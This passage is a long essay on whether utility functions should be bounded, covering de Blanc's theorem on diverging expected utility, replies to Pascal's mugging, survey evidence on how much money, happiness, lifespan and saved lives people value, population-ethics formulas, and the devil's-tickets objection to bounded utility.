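- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far. An environment is computable if some program could produce its responses to the agent's actions.
- The probabilities do not shrink too fast as the agent goes through the list of programs. Some computable rule gives a positive number for each program that its probability never falls below.
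- Utility is unbounded in a way that a program can track. This is true of every unbounded utility function that a program can calculate.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.

The proof considers an action that the agent has not yet tried. List all programs in order, and let L(n) be the largest number that any of the first n produces in response to the action. L(n) grows so fast that, for any function a program can calculate, L(n) is larger at infinitely many values of n. (It is a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given length can do before it stops.)

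For each program in the list, one can write another that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then responds to the new action with an outcome whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the first program's output. Because this rewriting is mechanical, there is a computable lower bound on the new programs' probabilities. L(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have utilities at least as large in absolute value as the reciprocal of their probability. Each of these hypotheses adds or subtracts at least 1 from the expected utility sum, so the sum cannot converge.

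A bounded utility function always has a finite expected value, so under these assumptions a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower bound, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent has no way to choose between policies.

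De Blanc thinks the fourth assumption is the most doubtful, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. Without it the theorem does not apply, though expected utility may still diverge for some utility functions. An agent could also have a utility function that no program can calculate, or consider fewer hypotheses. De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution.

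The second assumption matters as much as the lack of a bound. A commenter on the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of someone who values each planet at 1 and gives a universe with exactly n planets a probability of 1/2^n. Their utility is unbounded, but its expected value is only 2. Their beliefs are odd, though, because they have to treat a universe of 10^100 planets as extraordinarily improbable, even though it is easy to describe and even if good physics suggested we lived in one.

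Another option is to accept infinite expected utilities and compare them. The hyperreal numbers in *Evaluating the Infinite* allow this for some gambles, but using them requires dropping or rewriting the continuity axiom. This approach also brings back Pascal's wager, because any ordinary chance of an eternity in heaven, however small, is worth more than a St Petersburg game.

A bound on utility makes every expected utility finite, but it does not guarantee a best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t has utility t/(t + 1), and never pressing it has utility 0. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step before pressing is always better, and never pressing it is worst. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar case and also requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far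 enough in the future make little difference to total utility.

De Blanc's theorem is a good reason to bound the utility function of an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis. It is much less relevant to people, who consider a few possibilities at a time and care about more than their perceptions.

### What a bound does to the mugger

If utility has a ceiling, no prize is worth a certain loss when the chance of winning it is small enough. Suppose the ceiling is B above the status quo and paying the mugger lowers the victim's utility by c. The victim should then refuse whenever the probability they assign to the mugger keeping the promise is below c/B.

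We can measure both quantities in lives. If it costs $50,000 to save a life, losing five dollars is as bad as losing 10^−4 of a life. The threshold then depends on the bound as follows:

| Upper bound B, in lives | Refuse every promise if credence is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−7 |
| 1 million | 10^−10 |
| 1 trillion | 10^−16 |
| 10^50 | 10^−54 |

With a bound of a trillion lives, the threshold probability is 10^−16, which is also the probability Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's version. Someone slightly more sceptical would keep the money. But someone who gives the mugger one chance in a trillion should pay for a promise near the bound, since the expected benefit is about one life, 10,000 times the cost.

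The bound has to be low to protect the victim at more ordinary levels of doubt. Someone who would refuse every promise at a credence of one in a billion must have a bound of at most 100,000 lives. They should then prefer saving one person for certain to a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone on Earth, or be indifferent between the two. Such choices are among the main objections to a bound, as are the devil's tickets, a series of gambles on extra years of life.

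The mugging therefore supports a low bound only if people refuse because they place a limit on value. Several other explanations are possible.

### Larger promises, smaller chances

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the third premise. He suggests that the chance of having control over the fate of N people should be no more than roughly 1/N. In any population, only a few people can have sole control over what happens to nearly everyone, so a person picked at random is very unlikely to be one of them. Under this rule, the mugger gains nothing by promising 3↑↑↑3 lives instead of a googolplex, because the probability falls by the same factor as the number of lives rises.

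Yudkowsky objects in *Pascal's Muggle* that such a victim could never learn that the offer was real. Even if the mugger opened a fiery portal in the sky, the victim would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, and a century of sensory input at a million bits a second supplies only about 3 × 10^15. The victim would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex, because people alive today could then affect them all.

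The penalty is less troubling when stakes are no larger than the known universe. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and about 10^11 humans have lived so far. Under Hanson's rule, the probability that any given people would find themselves at the start of such a future is about 10^−68. But 226 bits of evidence can overcome those odds, and looking around a room provides far more than that.

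A partial repair works for the larger cases. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the victim's credence from 1/N to a billion divided by N. The expected benefit is then a billion lives, so the victim should pay while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious. He says that if he saw the portal, he would conclude that his original probability was wrong, and he admits that this is not logically consistent.

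Hanson's rule also isn't enough by itself, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life in expectation, which still justifies paying the mugger five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore combines the rule with the penalty for long descriptions. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected benefit falls to about 10^−30 of a life for any N, and the sum over all hypotheses should converge. He also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but that would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop. In 2013 he knew of nothing better than the combined penalty, though he still called the problem wide open.

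Some version of Hanson's idea probably explains many ordinary refusals of such offers. People become more suspicious as an offer gets better, like Bostrom's Pascal when the mugger raises the return from 10 to 2,000 times his money. Someone whose credence falls at least as fast as the promised value grows can turn down every mugger even if their utility is unbounded.

### Refusing threats and finding better uses for the money

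Someone who pays one mugger can expect to meet more of them. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that Yudkowsky's version of the problem disappears if the victim commits in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. A mugger who knows the victim will ignore threats has less reason to make them.

This policy does not help against Bostrom's mugger, who makes an offer instead of a threat. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds that some beings might want to mug people for its own sake, so a reputation for refusing would not deter them. To decide whether the policy is worthwhile, a victim with unbounded utility would also have to compare the threats it prevents with the tiny chance that a being carries one out because the victim refused, which is the kind of calculation the policy was supposed to avoid.

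It is still plausible that people refuse threats in ordinary life because they don't want to be exploited. Yudkowsky wondered whether his reaction came from an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make. A person with that instinct would refuse the mugger whether or not their utility was bounded.

Another reply is that someone with unbounded utility should refuse because five dollars can do more good elsewhere. If small chances of saving vast numbers of people matter so much, funding research into physics or the prevention of human extinction probably offers a better chance than giving the mugger the money. Yudkowsky similarly says that one expected life for five dollars is poor value compared with charities that try to prevent extinction.

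This may well be the right advice for an unbounded maximiser, but it doesn't remove the recklessness. Someone who refuses the mugger five dollars should still spend it, along with everything else they can spare, on whichever long shot looks best. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a mugger who exploits this by asking for a pint in a pub. The mugger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

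The reply also doesn't describe what people do, since someone who turns a mugger away usually spends the five dollars on something ordinary, such as lunch. The reply therefore doesn't weaken the inference from people's ordinary refusals to bounded utility.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, rejects the second premise. Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities, because people who maximise expected utility will otherwise end up needlessly poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith defends a weaker view, that a rational person may ignore such probabilities but doesn't have to. Both views develop Nicolas Bernoulli's suggestion to Cramer about the St Petersburg game.

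It is hard to say where the cut-off should be. The forum post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that this question has received little principled discussion. Another post, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them, so the cut-off would have to be below that.

Any cut-off also makes decisions depend on how one describes the possibilities, as Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million. If a factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal leak this year, they should take it seriously. But if the leak could come from any of 1,000 valves, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of failing, they could dismiss the valves one by one and ignore the whole risk. Barrington adds that such a person would not care whether a risk below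 the cut-off became much smaller.

Kosonen also finds that ignoring small probabilities violates the independence axiom. A trader could exploit someone who does this with a money pump, a series of exchanges that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation but still regards this money pump as a difficult challenge.

Unbounded utility has a similar weakness. The philosopher Vann McGee designed an infinite series of bets that each look favourable to someone with unbounded utility, but accepting them all guarantees a loss. No one could place infinitely many bets, however, whereas Kosonen's money pump needs only a few exchanges.

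These objections apply to ignoring small probabilities as a rule of rationality. The rule is much better as a description of how people behave, and it fits the low bids for the St Petersburg game. People who round the probability of the mugger's promised payoff down to zero will refuse to pay even if their utility is unbounded.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two cases to show why he thinks the size of the probability is the wrong thing to focus on. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for the change, he promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's deal, even if both had the same expected value, and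 he believes many people would agree.

Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our best understanding of the world, while magic would force us to abandon that understanding. On this view, a person may ignore outcomes that could happen only if some theory they scarcely believe were true. But deciding which theories are scarcely believed again requires a cut-off, now applied to theories instead of outcomes. The rule also doesn't stop Balfour's mugger, who relies on nothing outlandish.

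The two cases still help us judge how far refusal is evidence of a bound. If people turn down the magician but accept the warlord's deal, a limit on the value of saving lives is at most part of the explanation, since a small chance of saving millions of children still seems worth the money to them. Bounded utility could produce this pattern if the limit lay between millions and a quadrillion lives, but so could disbelief in magic.

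The warlord's deal would make a better test, because one can vary the number of children and the odds without making the story harder to believe. A person whose utility is bounded should reach a point where no number of additional children makes up for slightly worse odds.

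## Which human values seem to have a limit: money, life, other people, suffering

A person's utility could have a limit for some goods and not for others. Someone might want no more than ten million dollars and still think that saving the millionth child matters as much as saving the first. If their utility is the sum of separate amounts for money, their own life and other people, it has an upper bound only if each of those amounts has one. Evidence of a limit for one good therefore doesn't settle whether total utility is bounded.

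### Money

Economics textbooks often assume that people have unlimited wants. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this by asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. Participants picked one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

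Every lottery offered the same chance of winning. Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022) that the researchers used lotteries to keep people from thinking about the long hours, risky investments or crimes it could take to become rich.

Between 8 and 39 per cent of people in each country chose the top prize of $100 billion. In 86 per cent of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds reports in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (2022) that many people chose between $1 million and $10 million and few chose $1 billion, but a large group chose the top prize. That group included 32 per cent of American and 8 per cent of Chinese participants in the first of two rounds.

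Diminishing marginal utility alone doesn't explain why someone would choose $10 million when $100 billion is just as likely. More money is always better on the linear, logarithmic and bounded exponential curves compared earlier, so someone with any of those utility functions would choose the $100 billion. Choosing less suggests that the person's utility from money is bounded above because it reaches a peak, beyond which more money is no better or even worse.

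The people who chose $100 billion, whom Bain and Bongiorno describe as having unlimited wants, may also have bounded utility. Someone can always prefer more money even if their utility never exceeds a limit. To test for such a limit, the survey would have had to make the larger prizes less likely.

Wanting no more money also doesn't show that a person has run out of things to value. If it costs $50,000 to save a life, as in the mugger example, $100 billion would save two million people. The question was about people's own ideal lives, so those who chose $10 million are more likely to have pictured a house and an early retirement than a charitable foundation. They probably didn't decide that the two million lives were worth nothing. Reynolds notes that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would spend it on social problems, though most of them still planned to spend it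 on themselves.

Some economists pointed to older evidence that people always want more. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes the economist Richard Easterlin's analysis of American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Participants said which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants grow with income, so people on average want about two more goods than they have, however much they earn.

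Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used subsets. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer. The surveys listed only ten goods, so someone who had them all might still want something else, such as a boat. But the surveys also asked about wealth in general, and only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the amount people consider enough seems to depend partly on their circumstances.

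How much money people consider enough may also depend on what they already have. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future could be, describes a treadmill on which people believe one more thing would make their life almost as good as possible, then raise their expectations once they get it. Someone who would stop at $10 million today might want $50 million after having $10 million for a few years. The lottery survey measured what people expect to be enough, which may be less than they would want later.

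### Happiness at high incomes

Another way to look for a limit is to see whether happiness stops rising with income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who studies happiness, instead found that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness.

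The two sides then analysed Killingsworth's data together. *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levels off with income only among the least happy fifth of people. It stops rising for this group at an income of about $100,000, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. For people in the middle range of happiness, it keeps rising along the straight line, and for the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000.

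Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that moving the researchers' threshold changes the conclusion, and saw evidence of a plateau around $200,000. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, estimated the shape of the curve without assuming a threshold and found only weak evidence of flattening, even among unhappy people. Arslan also points out that the data are sparse above $200,000, which makes it hard to be confident about a plateau that starts there.

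Studies of other surveys also disagree about whether life satisfaction levels off as income rises. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, from the French statistics office, found that it levels off at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the UK, but only partially in Australia and the United States, at €60,000 and €80,000. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* let algorithms choose the shape of the curve for German, British and American data, and the resulting curves closely followed the logarithm of income.

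Few surveys include many rich people. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note in *The Happiness of Millionaires* that fewer than 1 per cent of participants in one long-running German survey had incomes above $120,000. To address this gap, Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 Americans with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129. The wealthy were clearly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 on a 7-point scale for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest, but the study doesn't prove that money causes the difference.

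Lagidze (2026, *In a 92-country survey of nearly 54,000 people*) reported no clear income at which well-being levelled off, though each increase added a little less. Average happiness probably keeps rising with income well beyond $100,000 a year.

This doesn't make utility unbounded. In *The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024), happiness rises almost exactly in line with the logarithm of income from $10,000 to over $500,000 a year. Killingsworth notes that a logarithm never reaches a plateau. But some bounded curves look almost the same over that range. For example, if x is annual income in dollars, the function

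u = x^0.3 / (x^0.3 + 28.5)

rises from 0.357 at $10,000 to 0.643 at $500,000 and can never exceed 1. Plotted against the logarithm of income, it stays so close to a straight line over this range that the gap is never more than about 0.6 per cent of the total rise. No survey of happiness could detect so small a difference.

The scale on which people report their happiness also has a maximum. If the maximum were 7 and each tenfold rise in income added one point, someone who scored 5 on $100,000 would score 7 on $10 million and couldn't report a higher score on $100 million. These surveys therefore can't show that happiness is unbounded, and where scores level off, the scale's maximum may be part of the reason.

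### A person's own life

Money is only a means to a good life, so people might stop wanting more of it long before they stop wanting more happiness, health or time. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people, and then another 6,239, how much of each they would ideally have.

Most of the ideals people reported were well below the maximum. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, people typically put their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem at 70 to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. More people wanted perfect health than perfect happiness. Their ideal lifespan averaged 90 years, and even with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median was only 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but below genius level.

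*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only about 15 per cent put the ideal level of life satisfaction at the top of the scale. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier. Ideals were higher in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD), even after allowing for how satisfied people already were.

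One reason to aim for less happiness is to leave room for something else. Krys and colleagues argue that many cultures treat happiness as one part of a good life alongside meaning, harmony and spirituality, and that some people worry that too much happiness leads them to neglect others. Giving up some happiness for more meaning doesn't imply that a person's life couldn't get better. The answers are also harder to interpret because the survey asked how the ideal or perfect person would respond, which may differ from what participants wanted for themselves.

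The answers about lifespan are easier to interpret, since a year means the same thing to everyone and people could name any number. If someone could stay young forever but would choose to live to 120, their utility from years of life seems to peak at that age. But most people answer many decades before they would have to act on their choice, and a healthy 119-year-old who still had plans might well want another year.

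The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living forever would be bad for anyone. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir of life has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold because everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams called a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on expecting to be alive anyway, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. He thought these desires give people reason to go on living. If a person's character stays the same, they will eventually satisfy or lose these desires. If their character keeps changing to supply new ones, the person living in a thousand years may be so different that the present person has no reason to want that future.

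If Williams is right, a life with a fixed character has a best length, so more years can't make its value grow without limit. John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures run out. Someone may want to climb a mountain once, to prove that they can, but good food, music, sex and prayer can be as enjoyable the thousandth time if enough time passes in between. If such pleasures kept their full value forever, the value of a life would grow in proportion to its length, without limit.

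Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa added in 2009 that a person who grows bored with particular activities over a long life need not become bored with everything. It also seems possible to forget, and a person who remembers little of a novel after fifty years can enjoy it again without becoming someone else. These replies make it doubtful that boredom limits how good a life can be, though Williams's worry about changes in character is harder to answer for a life of a million years than for one of 300.

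A person who never gets bored could still have bounded utility, because they might refuse the kind of gamble Aumann found unreasonable, in which they risk a long and happy life.

Some economists argue that biology limits how much value a person can feel. In Yukalov's summary of the argument, neurons can fire only so fast, so that value must stop rising at some point. The argument assumes that the brain represents an outcome's value by how fast certain neurons fire.

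This is a good reason to expect a limit on how intense a feeling can be at any one moment. But the limit may be far above what people ordinarily feel. Forethought describes a preliminary survey in which more than half of the participants said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Different or larger minds might be capable of much more intense feelings. A limit on intensity at each moment limits a life's total happiness only if the length of the life has a limit too.

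The outcome needed to reach a maximum firing rate may also change over time. The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, whom Yukalov cites for the argument, proposed in 2007 that evolution gave people a sense of happiness that measures success against a moving benchmark. In their model, a fisherman who usually catches ten fish might feel as happy as he can when he catches twenty, but once he is used to twenty, he needs thirty to feel the same way.

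The larger problem is that people care about things they will never feel. A father who buys life insurance wants his children to do well after his death. People can also judge that saving a billion lives is a thousand times as important as saving a million without feeling a thousand times as strongly about it, just as they can multiply two large numbers without picturing that many objects. A finite brain can follow the rule that each life counts equally, and that rule sets no upper limit on the value of saving lives.

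### Other people's lives

People are often unwilling to pay much more to save more lives, even though they should be if each life counts equally. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

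The offers probably don't measure how much people value the birds. If they did, the value of saving birds would seem to have a limit, and 2,000 birds would already be close to it, since they would be worth 91 per cent as much as 200,000. People should then prefer saving 2,000 birds for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving 200,000, but hardly anyone who thought about that choice would agree. The offers may instead reflect what people feel able to give to a good cause, or how sad they feel when they picture a single bird covered in oil.

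The psychologist Paul Slovic calls the loss of feeling at large numbers psychic numbing. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people were more willing to support a water project that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. A limit on the value of saving lives can't explain this result, because the number of lives saved was the same. People seem to have responded to the proportion of the camp that would be saved.

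Yukalov mentions numbing as support for bounded utility, but also says that our moral intuitions are poorly calibrated to very large numbers of deaths. If so, we shouldn't infer a limit from them. People also tend to correct themselves when they notice the problem. In surveys, the numbers usually matter more when each person sees both a small and a large programme than when separate groups each see only one. For up to a few million lives, numbing looks much more like a mistake than a considered view that additional lives matter less.

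Some philosophers have defended the view that an additional person counts for less when the population is large than when it is small. Thomas Hurka suggested this in 1983 as a way to avoid a consequence of the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. On the total view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

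In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a precise version. The value of a population of N people is their average wellbeing multiplied by

1 + k + k² + ... + k^(N−1) = (1 − k^N) / (1 − k),

where k is a number slightly below 1. The multiplier never exceeds 1/(1 − k), so if there is also a limit on how good each life can be, the value of the population is bounded above.

Suppose k falls short of 1 by one part in a trillion. The multiplier then has a limit of one trillion:

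| Number of people | Number they count as |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.95 billion |
| 100 billion | 95 billion |
| 1 trillion | 632 billion |
| 10 trillion | 999.95 billion |

For any population on Earth today, this is almost the same as the total view. But people with a wellbeing of 0.5 can't be worth more than 500 billion units in total, however many there are. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 are worth 995 billion, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow in this case.

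The formula also has strange results. Suppose there are already ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 50, which gives a value of about 50 trillion under the formula. If another ten trillion people come into existence with a wellbeing of 10, the average falls to 30 and the value to about 30 trillion. By this measure the world has become much worse, although the new people are glad to be alive and nobody else has lost anything. Ng himself preferred the total view for impartial judgements and accepted the Repugnant Conclusion.

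These theories show that a person can value other people's lives and still have bounded utility. But the formulas were chosen to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and do not measure how people value large populations.

**A sure utopia or a gamble on a better one.** Forethought asks about large populations more directly. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. They have no wars and little needless suffering, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Forethought then asks us to choose between having this future for certain and taking a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a future nearly as good as the best humanity could achieve, and otherwise ends in extinction.

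The best future could span the 10^22 stars that Forethought estimates humanity could reach, while the common-sense utopia stays within our solar system. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, and each star could support as much value as our own, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good as the sure utopia. Most people would probably still choose the utopia, and Forethought counts this as one reason to consider bounded views.

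Refusing the gamble implies that the near-best future is worth less than 100,000 common-sense utopias. That limit is far below 10^22 but still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Someone who also refuses a 60 per cent chance of the near-best future must think it less than 1.7 times as good as the utopia. This second refusal is better evidence in one way, because it can't be explained by people's tendency to ignore small probabilities.

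People might refuse either gamble for reasons unrelated to a limit. If they lose, everyone now alive dies, so they may be protecting themselves, their children or others they think we owe something. We could remove this reason by supposing that our own solar system will be a utopia whatever happens. The choice is then between one more utopia around a distant star for certain and a 0.001 per cent chance of utopias around all the other stars. The sure option is still appealing, but probably less so than when it also saves everyone on Earth.

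Numbing may explain much of what remains. Someone who hardly feels the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000 is unlikely to feel the difference between one star and 10^22. Forethought similarly warns that people may not be sensitive enough to the possible scale of the future. It doubts most views with a low limit, partly because of how they combine goods with bads and depend on distant civilisations. The intuition is some evidence that value is bounded, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because people make the same kind of error at scales where we can check it.

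### Suffering

Fewer people defend a limit on how bad things can be, though Arrow and Priebsch do, with functions that have limits both above and below. Forethought thinks any meaningful lower bound is implausible because, however terrible a future is, it seems it could be twice as bad if it were twice as large or the suffering in it were more intense.

A limit on how bad suffering can be is hard to accept. Suppose the badness of torture follows a bounded exponential curve, 1 − exp(−x/1,000,000,000), where x is the number of victims. With ten billion victims, badness is 99.995 per cent of the way to its limit. Preventing the torture of another ten billion people is then only as important as preventing the torture of about 45,000 in a world with no other victims. The additional victims suffer just as much as the others, so it would be hard to justify to them why their suffering matters so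 little.

A limit is easier to accept for the value of happy lives than for the badness of suffering. Many people think it is fine not to create another happy person, but wrong to create someone who will only suffer. They can believe that adding more happy people matters little once there are enough, without believing the same about adding more suffering.

Forethought also points out that a lower bound on value would justify alarming choices in a world already close to it. If more suffering hardly counts there, a small benefit could outweigh an enormous amount of it. On some bounded views, it could even be right to accept a coin toss between creating vastly more suffering and creating enough good to make up for the suffering that already exists.

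The biological argument only partly supports a floor. Pain, like pleasure, probably has a maximum intensity in a human brain, and human lives are finite, so there may be a worst possible human life. But this doesn't limit the number of people or animals who could suffer. Numbing also affects how people respond to disasters, but few would conclude that the later victims matter less.

Having no floor also causes problems. A mugger can then always threaten enough suffering to outweigh the victim's doubts, and small chances of terrible futures can dominate every decision. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future has a value of 1, extinction 0, and the worst feasible future −10,000. Extinction is then slightly better than a gamble that gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future and the best future otherwise. Even so, people find the consequences of a floor much harder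 to accept than those of a ceiling.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is best for goods that people want for themselves, in amounts they can easily imagine:

| Good | Kind of evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for one's own ideal life | Hypothetical choices by 7,860 people | $10,000 to $100 billion |
| Happiness at different incomes | Surveys of reported happiness | Mostly $10,000 to $500,000 a year, with about 2,200 wealthier people |
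| Length of one's own life | Stated ideals | Typical answers of 90 to 120 years |
| Saving animals and other people | Hypothetical payments and support | 2,000 to 200,000 birds; 4,500 refugees |
| Very large populations | Thought experiments | Up to 10^22 stars |
| Vast amounts of suffering | Thought experiments | No upper limit |

The surveys that cover large sums of money did not test how people trade the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and the studies of saving lives cover only numbers far smaller than the population of a single country. The only evidence about numbers of lives as large as those in Pascal's mugging is what people say about imaginary cases.

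## Objections to a bound: small risks and distant facts

If utility is bounded, people should refuse some gambles that look excellent, and the value of helping someone today can depend on how many people lived in another galaxy long ago. These are objections to a bound, even though Aumann's example of a long and happy life and Bostrom's mugger make one look sensible.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

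| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

Someone who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looks favorable. Few people would give up a sure year of life for the last ticket.

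Yudkowsky had devised a similar puzzle, based on an argument by Wei Dai. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes a person who will probably live for 10^(10^10) years and can exchange this prospect for a 1 in 10^1,000 chance of an unimaginably longer life. Most people want to refuse, but a long series of small, attractive trades leads from the first prospect to the second.

To keep everyone with unbounded utility trading, the devil has to make the lifespans grow quickly. If utility is the logarithm of the number of years (plus one, so that death counts as zero), each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and the trades stop being worthwhile after the 999th, when the person has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the night. But if the devil squares the number of years each time, from ten to 100 to 10,000, utility doubles with every trade and the person never stops.

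### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

The same problem arises for any good that can keep growing. If a view is not timid, there is some small cut in probability, say 0.1 per cent, that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for. If we start with any guaranteed payoff, about 13,800 such trades bring the probability down to one in a million, and more trades bring it as close to zero as we like.

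Each prospect in this series is better than the one before. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff at the start, however good that payoff is, so the view is reckless. Every view is therefore timid, reckless or non-transitive.

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that betterness is transitive, so they can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But no utility function can represent such a ranking, because if A's utility is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is higher than C's. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that no view can satisfy all our intuitions against recklessness along with three plausible principles: that betterness is never circular, that any outcome could be better or worse, and, roughly, that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens (minimal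 dominance).

As explained in the first section, someone who maximizes expected utility is reckless if their utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. The timidity remains however small the added risk is. If M is the least upper bound, some payoff has a utility above 0.999999M, and someone certain of that payoff should refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of losing it, whatever the prize.

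The same choice arises in other theories of risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a function r turns each probability into a weight, so a chance p of a prize y is worth r(p) × u(y). A cautious person gives small chances less weight than usual, but still more than zero, so they are reckless if their utility is unbounded. Ignoring small probabilities prevents recklessness, but Beckstead and Thomas find that even their improved version of this rule has a strange result. If the chance of creating 10^80 lives is just below the cut-off, it is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the cut-off, of creating one life.

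### Where a bounded agent stops trading

Suppose a person's utility from extra years of life is 1 − exp(−years/100), the bounded curve from earlier sections. The first five tickets are then worth the following:

| Years | Probability | Utility if the ticket works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0952 | 0.0951 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.6321 | 0.6309 |
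| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.99995 | 0.99696 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | just under 1 | 0.99601 |

The person makes the first three trades and refuses the fourth. The utility of a thousand years is already so close to the upper bound that nine thousand more years cannot make up for a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything. Offering a million years or 10^50,000 years would not change the decision. Even if the thousand years were guaranteed, this person should refuse to take a 1 in 20,000 risk of immediate death in exchange for a life of any length.

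Raising the ceiling only delays the refusal. If we replace 100 in the formula with a billion, the person accepts ten trades, then refuses the one that would take them from 10 billion years to 100 billion.

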